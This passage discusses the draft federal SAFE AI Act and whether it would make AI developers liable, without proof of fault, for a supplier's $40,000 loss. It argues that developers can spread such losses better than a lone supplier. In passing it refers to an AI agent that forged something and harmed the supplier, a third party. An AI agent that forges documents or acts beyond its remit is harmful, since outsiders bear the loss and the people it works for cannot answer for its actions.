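The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, comes closer to solving the supplier's problem. *Transformer* reported in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The supplier is a third party, and nobody intended the agent to forge anything. If the final wording made developers pay without proof of fault, the supplier could recover its $40,000 from a developer that had done nothing wrong. As of December 4, the bill was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If Congress passed it, most of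 its measures would take effect 18 months later.

Somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer can spread it across thousands of customers, while the supplier would bear it alone. This is a reason to favor such a law, even though opponents might say it would discourage companies from releasing useful agents.
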